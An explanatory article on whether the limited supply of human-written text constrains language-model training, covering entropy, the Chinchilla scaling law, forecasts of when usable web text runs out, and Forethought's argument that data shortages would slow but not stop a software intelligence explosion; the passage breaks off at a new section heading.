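# Is human-written text a limit on training more capable language models?

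## What the question is and what it takes to understand it

A language model is a program that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. A model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which uses an enormous body of text to adjust the model so that it gradually gets better at predicting each next piece. People wrote most of that text, including web pages, books, scientific papers, forum threads and computer code. For years developers have improved their models by making them larger and training them on more text, but the supply of human writing grows much more slowly than the computing power available to process it. This raises the question of whether human-written text limits how capable language models can become.

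Human-written text could limit training in at least three ways. Developers may run out of text that their models have not been trained on. The text may also contain too little information, because writing is only partly predictable, and a model that has learned everything predictable in it cannot improve further by training to predict it. Or the text may record too little skill, so that a model trained to imitate it ends up about as good as the people who wrote it. Any of these problems can occur without the others. For example, a model trained on a quadrillion words of small talk would have plenty of text but would learn very little mathematics.

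Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes the worry about skill in terms of a "human-quality ceiling", which is roughly the best data that one can easily derive from human experts and what they have built. It also distinguishes poor data from missing data. For instance, the web holds many finished financial models in Excel but few records of an expert building one step by step.

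### Tokens, entropy and cross-entropy

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In large samples of English, a token averages about 0.8 words, or four bytes of plain text, according to *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022). At that rate, a 100,000-word novel is about 125,000 tokens. The exact count depends on the software that splits the text, and common versions average between two and five bytes per token.

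To say how much information a token carries, researchers use entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is before one sees it. If outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because most tosses bring no surprise: the best possible code would need about 47 bits, on average, to record a hundred of them.

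That figure assumes that whoever designs the code knows how biased the coin is. Someone who works from estimated probabilities q instead of the true ones pays the cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x)

For the same coin, a person who assumes that it is fair needs 1 bit per toss, and one who puts heads at 80% needs 0.52 bits. A person who puts heads at the correct 90% needs 0.47 bits, which is the entropy and the lowest value that any choice of q can give. Overconfidence raises the number again, to 0.68 bits for a person who puts heads at 99%.

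Letters work the same way. Suppose that after "th" the next letter is *e* half of the time, *a* a quarter of the time, and *i* or *o* an eighth of the time each (invented figures). The entropy is then 1.75 bits. A model that assigns equal probability to those four letters has a cross-entropy of 2 bits, and one that assigns equal probability to the whole alphabet has 4.7. More context changes the entropy itself. After "the cat sat on th" the next letter is almost certainly *e*, so the entropy is close to zero. The entropy rate of a language is the average entropy per letter over a long text, given all the preceding text. Claude Shannon first estimated it for English in 1951 by having people guess letters.

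A model's loss is its cross-entropy on real text, and pretraining consists of lowering it. The loss is measured by averaging −log q over the tokens that actually came next, where q is the probability the model gave each one. This doesn't require the true probabilities for text, which nobody knows. Work on language models mostly uses natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats per token (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

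### The Chinchilla scaling law

How far the loss falls depends on the size of the model and on how much text it processes. The standard formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Their team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted the final losses with

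L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. People usually call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model that the team built to test it.

E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, so Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text. This loss is irreducible within the formula, since neither more parameters nor more data lowers it. A/N^α is the loss added by a model's finite size, even if the model is perfectly trained. B/D^β is the further loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. A shortage of text therefore affects D, and a shortage of information affects E. The formula has no term for skill because it describes only how well a model predicts the text it is given, whoever wrote it.

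Two years later Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit. The team, at the research institute Epoch AI, had no access to the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. Their constants came out quite different:

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
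| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The original team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. The paper also rounded its constants (E to 1.69, α to 0.34, β to 0.28), and rounding β alone shifts the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The refit is the better guide, though some of its constants are imprecise. The standard error on B is 1,293, compared with 0.03 on E.

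With the refitted constants, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens should have a loss of 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or about 1.97 nats per token. The floor of 1.82 is more than nine tenths of that. This fraction doesn't measure how much the model has learned of what text can teach, because the formula doesn't relate loss to ability, and a small drop in average loss can come from getting the rare, difficult tokens right. The two smaller terms shrink slowly. Halving one takes about seven times as many parameters, and halving the other takes about seven times as many tokens.

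E is an uncertain estimate of the entropy of text. Converted at four characters per token, the two values in the table give 0.61 and 0.66 bits per character, which is plausible for English. But E is an extrapolation to infinite model size and infinite data, and it depends on the shape of the formula. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, found that adding the size and data terms gave an error about three times larger than that of a formula in which the scarcer of the two dominates. In their preferred fit, E landed on 0.5, the lowest value they had allowed. Their models were small and their text was different, so 0.5 is not a competing estimate of the entropy. However, the same fit predicted the losses of a larger, held-out model to within 0.3%. A scaling law can apparently forecast well over the range that matters to developers while leaving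 E almost undetermined.

### From a compute budget to a number of tokens

Training cost ties N and D together. Developers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and a good approximation is

C ≈ 6ND

For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out the corrections takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

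With C fixed, a larger model must be trained on less text. The loss is lowest where making the model slightly larger would reduce the loss by as much as the accompanying cut in data would raise it, which in the formula is the point where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. A model at that point is compute-optimal. Because α and β are nearly equal, the best N and the best D both grow roughly as the square root of C, so their ratio changes little as C grows. The ratio itself comes from the measured constants, not from theory, and is about 20 tokens per parameter for ordinary dense models, which use all their parameters on every token.

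Besiroglu and colleagues pointed out that the original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas their own imply about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues had also estimated the optimum in two more direct ways, by training models of fixed size for different lengths of time and by training models of different sizes on fixed compute budgets, and both gave roughly 20. They used the lower figure for Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, took about as much compute to train but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

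Twenty tokens per parameter is only a rule of thumb. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) counted the original models' parameters in three ways, which differed by up to 15%, and still got about 20 each time. But the refit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 for budgets of 10²⁶ FLOP and above, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports an optimum of 10 to 12 on two newer collections of web text.

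Taking 20 as given, one can turn any budget into an amount of text. If D = 20N, then N = D/20, and C = 6 × (D/20) × D. Solving for D gives

D = √(20C/6)

Gopher's budget was 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. Multiplying that by 20 and dividing by 6 gives 1.92 × 10²⁴, and the square root is 1.39 × 10¹², or 1.39 trillion tokens, for a model of about 69 billion parameters. These figures almost exactly match Chinchilla's. Because of the square root, a hundredfold increase in compute requires only ten times as much text. Even so, a budget of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would require about 400 trillion tokens, roughly what Villalobos and colleagues estimate to be the whole usable stock of public human text.

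### Epochs, overtraining and mixture-of-experts models

D counts the tokens a model processes, including any repeats. One full pass through the training data is an epoch. Training for four epochs on a trillion unique tokens makes D four trillion, though the developer needed only one trillion tokens of text. The number of passes can also vary between sources in the same training set. Chinchilla, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but through only three quarters of its books. The models behind the scaling law trained for less than one epoch overall, so the law in its original form treats every token as new and doesn't estimate how much repeated tokens help.

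Compute-optimal training also minimises only the compute used in training. A large model takes more compute than a small one every time somebody uses it, so a developer who expects heavy use may prefer to train a smaller model on more text than the optimum. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) calls this by its usual name, overtraining. An overtrained model keeps improving with the extra text, but it improves less than a larger model would have with the same training compute.

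Overtraining is now normal. Huang and colleagues collected figures for 257 published models and found that the median dense model with 1 to 10 billion parameters trains on 1,040 tokens per parameter, counting repeated tokens. Between 10 and 100 billion parameters, the median is 210. Any estimate of how fast developers use up text depends on this ratio. At 210 tokens per parameter, Gopher's compute budget would train a model of about 21 billion parameters on 4.5 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

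Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which the network contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Only a small share of the parameters is therefore active on any one token. These models do best with more text per active parameter than dense models do. For a budget of 10²² FLOP, *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the optimum is 88.6 billion tokens and 18.8 billion parameters for a dense model, and 136.9 billion tokens and 12.2 billion active parameters for a model with 32 experts.

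### Three answers

People who use much the same formulas draw different conclusions from them. One view is that progress will slow as the text runs out. Villalobos and colleagues expect training sets to match the available stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032 if trends continue, and argue that such text cannot sustain scaling beyond this decade. Forethought holds that data shortages will slow progress but not stop it, because better methods get the same ability from less data and AI systems can learn to produce better data than any people have produced. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that the real limit is how models learn, since a person grows up on some 200 million tokens of language while a leading model needs tens or hundreds of trillions.

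## The view that usable text will run out and scaling will slow

Training sets for language models more than double every year, while usable text on the internet grows by less than 10% a year, according to figures from Villalobos and colleagues that Nature printed in December 2024. The case for a slowdown is that, at these rates, training sets will overtake the stock of usable text before long, whatever its size today.

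Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a developer who runs out of new text can lower the loss only by building a larger model. With the refitted constants and D fixed at 300 trillion tokens, the data term stays at about 0.011 nats. A compute-optimal model for that much text would have 15 trillion parameters, and its finite size would add another 0.013 nats to the loss, which is the most that extra parameters could remove. Each increase in size lowers the loss by less than the one before, until the gains level off. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the forecast's authors, said that without more data "you can't really scale up your models efficiently anymore" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*).

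### How much text there is

To estimate the size of the public web, Villalobos and colleagues estimated how many pages Google has indexed. They chose 100 words, measured the share of pages containing each one in a large collection of cleaned web pages, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word appears on one page in a thousand, for example, and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The 100 words gave a median estimate of 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

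An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. That gives

250 × 10⁹ pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁴ tokens

or 437.5 trillion before rounding. The authors worked with a range of values for each quantity instead of a single number, and they report a somewhat higher median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

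Two adjustments turn this raw stock into the effective stock. First, developers discard most of the text they collect from the web. The forecast assumes they keep 10% to 40% of it, which leaves 51 to 204 trillion of the 510 trillion tokens. Second, a model learns almost as much from the first few passes over a text as from new text, so the forecast multiplies the stock by up to five. Together, these adjustments give an effective stock of between 51 trillion and about 1,000 trillion tokens.

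Villalobos and colleagues estimate in their paper that the effective stock is about 400 trillion tokens. In their summary of the paper, they give roughly 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The difference between the two estimates is small, because training sets would grow from 300 trillion to 400 trillion tokens in about four months.

### How fast developers use it

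To estimate demand for text, Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to the sizes of past training sets, which grew about 2.4 times a year. The largest set with a published size was the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024. OpenAI and Google had not published the sizes for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Villalobos and colleagues inferred about 13 trillion tokens for each model from estimates that its training took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming 20 tokens per parameter.

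Simple extrapolation suggests that training sets will be as large as the stock of usable text around 2028. A training set of 15 trillion tokens in 2024 grows to 36 trillion in 2025, 86 trillion in 2026, 207 trillion in 2027 and almost 500 trillion in 2028. Over the same four years, a stock of 400 trillion tokens that grows by 7% a year reaches about 520 trillion.

Training sets cannot keep growing at that rate unless computing power does too, and computing power is limited by electricity, chip production and money. The second projection therefore starts from an existing forecast of the compute used in each year's largest training run, which includes scenarios where spending reaches 1% of gross world product, and converts it to tokens at 20 per parameter. This curve follows the historical trend until about 2030 and then flattens. The final projection gives the two probability distributions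 equal weight.

Under this mixture, the median year in which one training run would use the whole effective stock is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. The run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP if the stock is 400 trillion tokens, or about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP if it is 300 trillion.

Overtraining brings forward the date when usable text runs out. A developer who overtrains by a factor of five uses 100 tokens per parameter, which requires about 2.2 (√5) times as much text for the same compute. Training sets grow by close to that much in a year, so the date moves to 2027, with a training run of about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

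The paper uses a small economic model to choose the factor of five. In the model, a developer divides a fixed amount of compute between training a model and running it for customers, who buy more when the model is better and less when it costs more. If doubling the price roughly halves demand, the most profitable model is close to compute-optimal. If doubling the price cuts demand to a quarter, overtraining by about five times is most profitable. If customers are even more sensitive to price and quality, the best factor can reach 100, and the stock of text would then have run out by 2025. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 about tenfold. The paper predicts less overtraining in the very largest models, where it costs the most.

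### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

The first version of the forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), was much more alarming. It separated high-quality text from everything else and projected that the high-quality stock would run out in the first half of 2024. The median date was 2024.5 based on the historical trend and 2024.1 based on the projection from compute. For low-quality text, the corresponding medians were 2032 and 2040.

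High-quality text meant text that had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review for a scientific paper or upvotes for a shared web page. The estimate of how much existed was based on the contents of three well-known training sets. About half of each was scraped web text, and the rest was mostly books, papers, news and code. The calculation started with estimates of all the world's digitised books, scientific papers and public code, and assumed that these would make up 30% to 50% of a larger set with a similar mix. This gave a total of 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens. Because books and papers were scarce, keeping a similar mix meant including only a small part of the web.

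Two findings from 2023 overturned this reasoning, as Villalobos and colleagues explain. One team showed that carefully filtered web text alone could train better models than curated collections, which raised the estimated stock of high-quality text about fivefold. Another showed that a model could train on the same text several times without much harm, which raised the effective stock another two to five times. Altogether, the estimate grew from about 10 trillion tokens to about 300 trillion. If training sets grow by a factor of 2.4 each year, a stock 30 times as large lasts only about four years longer.

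In 2024, Meta's training set for Llama 3 exceeded the 2022 estimate of all high-quality text, as forecast. Text did not run out, however, because developers had changed their minds about which text was good enough. The revised forecast could be wrong in the same way, since it also depends on a judgement about which text is worth keeping.

### Sutskever and "peak data"

The view reached a wide audience through Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist. In December 2024, he told an audience at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" (Dastin, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, Reuters, 2024). He argued that computing power was still growing but data was not, "because we have but one internet". PetaPixel's *Have AI Companies Run Out of Training Data?* (2025) quotes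 him as saying that "we have achieved peak data and there'll be no more", a play on "peak oil". Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reports that he called data the fossil fuel of AI, created once and now used up.

Elon Musk went further a few weeks later. In an interview that Rogelberg covered, he claimed that AI training had exhausted the sum of human knowledge "basically last year", meaning 2024.

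Taken literally, neither remark fits the estimates above. The largest published training set of 2024 equaled about 3% of the text in Google's index, and perhaps 7% to 30% of the text worth keeping, depending on how strict the filter is. Sutskever and Musk may have meant unpublished training sets, or only the best text, but the reports of their remarks contain no figures to settle this.

Sutskever was more cautious than before when he spoke to Patel in November 2025, saying that pretraining "will run out of data" at some point because the data is "very clearly finite". He also mentioned reports that Google had found a way to get more out of pretraining. By then, his main claim was about scale in general. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, doubted that another hundredfold increase would transform everything, and expected progress to depend on new ideas again. He has an interest in that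 being true, since his company, Safe Superintelligence, has much less money than the largest developers and is betting on research. Still, Villalobos and colleagues share his premise that computing power grows faster than text, and their figures support it.

### How many tokens a larger model needs

The crossing at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP depends on the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which comes from experiments that used at most 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than ten million times less. Vladimir Nesov examined this extrapolation in an online essay, *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* (2024). The rule holds at every scale only if the best amount of data grows exactly as the square root of compute C. If it grows as C^b, with b slightly above 0.50, the ratio of tokens to parameters rises slowly with compute, and the rise adds up over a ten-million-fold increase.

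Published measurements of b differ enough to change estimates of how much text a large model needs. The Chinchilla team's estimates ranged from 0.50 to 0.54. Experiments at Meta gave 0.53, which implies 41 tokens per parameter at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the same scale, the Chinese developer DeepSeek's exponent of 0.47 implies 12 tokens per parameter, and an exponent of about 0.59, from a plot by the company Imbue, implies 154. Nesov concluded that the best ratio for very large models could lie anywhere from 20 to 200. At 60 tokens per parameter, a run of 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need 260 trillion tokens, compared with about 150 trillion at 20 tokens per parameter.

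In the same essay, however, Nesov allowed much more repetition than Villalobos and colleagues had. If a developer trained on 100 trillion good tokens 20 times, the text would be enough for training runs of up to 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. With 2025 chips, such a run would need about 30 gigawatts of power and $800 billion of equipment, so on those assumptions developers could run short of money before they ran short of text.

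Nesov has since done the calculation year by year, using estimates of the chips and data centres that a leading company will have. In the new calculation, Nesov assumes that 200 trillion unique tokens are available, perhaps half of them text, and that the largest models use a mixture-of-experts design. Starting from 40 tokens per parameter for a dense model, Nesov uses 120 for a model that activates an eighth of its parameters for each token, and 240 for one that activates a thirtieth.

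The row for 2028 works as follows. Suppose that a company has 10 gigawatts of computing equipment and devotes 3 gigawatts to pretraining its largest model. That is enough power for about 2.4 million processors of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, each capable of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Running for three months at 40% of their peak speed, they perform about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. With D = 240N, the cost formula C = 6ND becomes C = 1,440N², so the best model would have

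N = √(2 × 10²⁸ / 1,440) ≈ 3.7 × 10¹² active parameters

and would train on

D = 240 × 3.7 × 10¹² ≈ 9 × 10¹⁴ tokens

The company wants 900 trillion tokens, 4.5 times the 200 trillion it has. Nesov assumes it would make up the difference with two equal factors of √4.5, or about 2.1. It would train on its text 2.1 times and use the remaining compute for a model 2.1 times as large as the ideal, with 7.9 trillion active parameters and about 240 trillion in total.

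The same method gives these figures for other years:

| Year | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens wanted | Shortfall | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 120 | 160 trillion | none | 0.8 |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 120 | 350 trillion | 1.75× | 1.3 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 240 | 900 trillion | 4.5× | 2.1 |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 240 | 3,000 trillion | 15× | 3.9 |

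Part of the jump between 2027 and 2028 comes from the change in design. If the 2028 model kept to 120 tokens per active parameter, it would need about 630 trillion tokens, or 3.2 times the available text. A dense model at 40 tokens per parameter would need 365 trillion, or 1.8 times the available text. A developer who is short of text can therefore choose a design that needs less of it, but would get less from the same compute.

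The other inputs are no more certain. The share of a company's equipment that goes into one training run is a guess, though halving the compute for 2028 still leaves a 3.2-fold shortfall. The 200 trillion tokens are also an assumption. They match the top of the range that Villalobos and colleagues would keep from the web, but Nesov's figure includes images and other data. With only 100 trillion tokens of text, the 2028 shortfall would double to ninefold. The rule of splitting the shortfall equally between repetition and model size is a loose reading of one recent set of experiments.

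New text still runs short by 2028 after all these changes. Even the old rule of 20 tokens per parameter would require 260 trillion tokens at that year's compute. Nesov's table also agrees fairly well with the older forecast, whose 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP falls between Nesov's estimates for 2028 and 2029.

### How far errors in the stock could move the date

The best argument for the 2028 forecast is that it would change little even if the estimate of the stock of text were quite wrong. Training sets are growing 2.4 times a year and the stock is growing 7%, so if the stock were twice as large, training sets would catch up with it only about ten months later. Pablo Villalobos, the lead author, told Nature that even a tenfold increase would delay the date by only around three years.

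The estimate of the number of pages in Google's index could easily be off by a factor of two. Villalobos and colleagues collected their counts through Google's programming interface, which returns about twice as many results as the ordinary search page for the same words. If the search page is correct, the crossing comes ten months earlier. They also assume that English makes up about 45% of the web, as it does in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. If the share is instead 20%, as one survey of languages online found, the web would be 2.25 times as large and the crossing would come about a year later.

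Developers also may not be able to get every page in Google's index. Common Crawl holds only 75 billion distinct addresses, less than a third of the estimated index. A developer limited to Common Crawl would run out of text about a year and a half sooner.

The quality cut matters about as much. Keeping 40% of the web instead of 10% moves the crossing by some 20 months, and the history of the forecast suggests that even larger changes in the cut are possible. The cut also interacts with repetition. *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* cites small experiments in which training twice on the better half of a dataset gave better results than training once on all of it. If that holds at scale, developers may do best to select 50 trillion tokens and repeat them five times, even when 250 trillion are available. The usable stock would then depend on the training method as well as on how much people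 have written.

The web's growth rate is the most puzzling input to the forecast. Google's index has fluctuated over the past decade with no clear upward trend, even though the number of internet users grows by nearly 2% a year and the number of Wikipedia pages by 2.6%. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that old pages may disappear about as fast as new ones appear, since studies find that between 2% and 16% of links break each year. Google may also be holding its index to a fixed size, or the measurements may miss growth outside the West. Changing the assumed growth of the stock from zero to 10% a year moves the projected date when text runs out by less than six months.

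The text available for training could shrink even while the web grows. In an audit described by Nature, Shayne Longpre of the Data Provenance Initiative and his colleagues looked at the most heavily used web sources in three large training sets. They found that the share of text that websites close to automated collection rose from under 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024. If a third of the text on the whole web were lost, the date when usable text runs out would come about six months sooner.

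An error in the estimated growth rate of training sets would change the forecast much more. In 2022 the same authors estimated that training sets doubled every 15.8 months, or grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, training sets growing at that slower rate would match the supply of usable text in about 2031. The faster rate is harder to check than it used to be, because several leading developers no longer publish the sizes of their training sets.

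Scaling would not necessarily slow even if training datasets grew as large as the stock of public text in 2028. When Villalobos and colleagues first forecast when this would happen, several members of their team estimated the probability that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040, and their average was about 20%. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues wrote that progress after 2030 would require new methods, which they expected developers to find once data became scarce enough to justify the spending. Sutskever also suggested in his 2024 talk that AI systems might generate new data themselves. A shortage of public text would cause a lasting slowdown only if such substitutes arrived too late or worked too poorly.

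## The view that a shortage of data slows progress without stopping it

Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to overcome the shortage partly because training methods keep improving. Better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 2.5 each year, which is close to the rate at which training sets grow. These methods could make up for the shortage if enough of that gain comes from learning more from the same text, but Villalobos and colleagues did not know how much of it does. They ruled out paying people to write more, because ten million people typing all day for a year would produce 70 trillion words at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

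Some researchers expect that AI systems will eventually do AI research themselves, and that each improvement will then bring the next one sooner, even without more computer chips. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion. Its September 2026 essay concludes that a lack of data would slow the early stages of the explosion, but that progress would still accelerate.

### Three kinds of shortage in three phases

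Forethought, crediting Herbie Bradley, distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A shortage of quantity means too little of a kind of data that developers already have, such as encyclopedia articles or coding exercises of a given difficulty. A shortage of quality means that the data shows the right skill but at too low a level. Adding experts' worked solutions to hard mathematics problems would help, as would removing bad examples. A shortage of coverage means that the data doesn't show the skill at all, as when it contains no examples of people operating factory machines. The forecasts of when text will run out concern only quantity.

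The essay also divides future progress into phases. First, developers keep scaling up much as they do now, until AI systems match people at AI research. Then comes the software intelligence explosion, which happens inside data centres and mainly raises AI's ability at AI research. Finally, AI systems spread through the economy and learn thousands of particular jobs. Forethought expects these effects:

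| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Already reduces the gains from pretraining | Already reduces the gains from pretraining | May require new data for much of the research process |
| Software intelligence explosion | No significant effect | Harder to improve above the level of top experts | Little writing exists about newly invented techniques |
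| Wide deployment | – | – | No data for most jobs at first, but AI learns them quickly |

Forethought accepts that scarce text already weakens pretraining somewhat. In the first row it makes a larger concession, that gaps in what the data covers could significantly delay the automation of AI research. Code is plentiful, but few records show a researcher deciding which experiment is worth running. Reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards, could fill the gap, but the skills it teaches still seem to carry over only weakly to other tasks. If that continues, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job. The essay's case for acceleration applies only once AI has got through this phase.

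In this scheme, the second phase starts when a company's AI systems alone would make about as much research progress as its human researchers would without any AI developed after 2020. Together, the AI systems and researchers might do ten times as much mental work as the researchers alone. If half of software progress depends on mental work and the rest on compute, software progress speeds up by √10, or about threefold. Forethought estimates that AI progress as a whole would be about twice as fast.

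### Getting the same ability from less data

Forethought argues that progress need not end when training sets stop growing, even though they grew enormously during the years of rapid progress. Its reason is that forecasts of an intelligence explosion extrapolate software progress, which means reaching the same ability with less compute and less data. Researchers can also run as many experiments as they like on the same data.

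This answer works best if recent software progress came from better algorithms, but much of it may not have. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, guesses that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At that rate, the gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would be about a millionfold, yet the two models' designs are not very different. Ho suspects that much of the gain came from better data, including cleaner web text and synthetic data aimed at particular skills. Forethought finds this quite plausible. If Ho is right, the quality of the available data could still limit progress, even if the quantity does not.

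Ho's other explanation is that some improvements help more in larger training runs. He cites experiments in which a modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. These gains would run out if compute stopped growing. Forethought agrees that this could prevent an explosion altogether, but classes it as a shortage of compute. That seems fair, since a developer with fixed compute cannot process ever more text.

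### Above the level of human experts

Developers now spend heavily on data that captures expert skill. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for training. But developers can't buy examples above the human-quality ceiling, because no human has the skill to produce them. AI systems would have to make better examples than those they learned from, perhaps by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual, and the next model would be trained on the result. They could also build problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Human experts already build some tasks that they cannot solve themselves, so Forethought expects improvement above the ceiling to be harder but possible. In many fields the data is already close to the ceiling, and if software progress in those fields has not slowed, the ceiling's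 effect must be small. Forethought thinks this may well be the case but gives no measurements.

A second difficulty, which the essay calls a paradigm tax, comes from new techniques. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs. When an AI system invents a replacement, no such writing will exist for it. Adding a few research papers to the next training set would help only a little, because models need examples of a concept in many different settings to learn it well. AI might therefore match people on existing techniques but fall behind them on those it invents. It could generate many varied examples of each new technique, or learn from fewer, but either would take time and compute.

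### Whether an equal delay leaves acceleration intact

Forethought argues that both difficulties cannot stop progress from speeding up, because they delay every stage by about the same factor. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence, an ability far beyond any human's. With a shortage of data, the two stages might take six months and one and a half months. Each is 50% longer, but the second still takes a quarter as long as the first.

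For a constant factor this is correct. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the condition under which algorithmic progress accelerates by itself:

d log Ȧ / d log A > 1

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given ability, and Ȧ is the rate at which it improves. The condition means that raising A by 1% must raise Ȧ by more than 1%. In an invented example, Ȧ = A^1.2 / k, where k is the handicap from a lack of data. The proportional growth rate, Ȧ/A, is then A^0.2 / k, which rises with A for any constant k. But if the handicap grows as A^0.3, the growth rate is proportional to A^−0.1, so proportional growth slows as A rises.

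Forethought expects the handicap to stay constant because, above the ceiling, neither the next improvement nor the one after it can draw on human experts. But without their help, good data could still become harder to make from one level to the next, for instance because longer and harder tasks take more work to check. The essay also mentions a more favourable possibility, that data gets gradually harder to improve on the way up to the ceiling. Past trends would then already include the resulting slowdown, and passing the ceiling would remove it. Forethought leans towards a single slowdown at the ceiling instead.

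The essay is not quite consistent about the paradigm tax. According to its summary, every new technique imposes about the same tax, but according to the main text, the tax should disappear once AI can learn new techniques efficiently. The second version is more favorable to acceleration, if AI gets that far. A reader commenting on the essay suggested that it might not, because keeping good judgement as the research frontier moves requires learning from few examples. On this view, a real explosion may have to wait until AI learns about as efficiently as people do.

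The argument also assumes that progress would accelerate if data were no problem. That depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, estimates r from the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing power, which together raised research effort at a continuous rate of about 1.15 a year. If software efficiency triples each year, a continuous rate of 1.1, r is about 0.95. If it improves tenfold each year, Ho's figure, the rate is 2.3 and r is 2.

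If half of that 2.3 came from collecting human expertise, which runs out at the ceiling, the remaining half would give an r of only 1. A shortage of data would then lengthen each stage and also remove part of the evidence that the stages get shorter at all. Ho and Whitfill accept that an explosion would look less likely if most software progress came from better data, though they add that AI might improve data by itself. Forethought concedes that existing forecasts, including its author's own, are too aggressive if better data becomes much harder to make.

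AI progress may have little room to absorb a slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, a one-point gain has raised productivity by about 9%, though this seems to be rising. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. This is a judgement, and it is much more plausible if the handicap from data stays constant than if it grows.

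### Learning jobs outside the data centre

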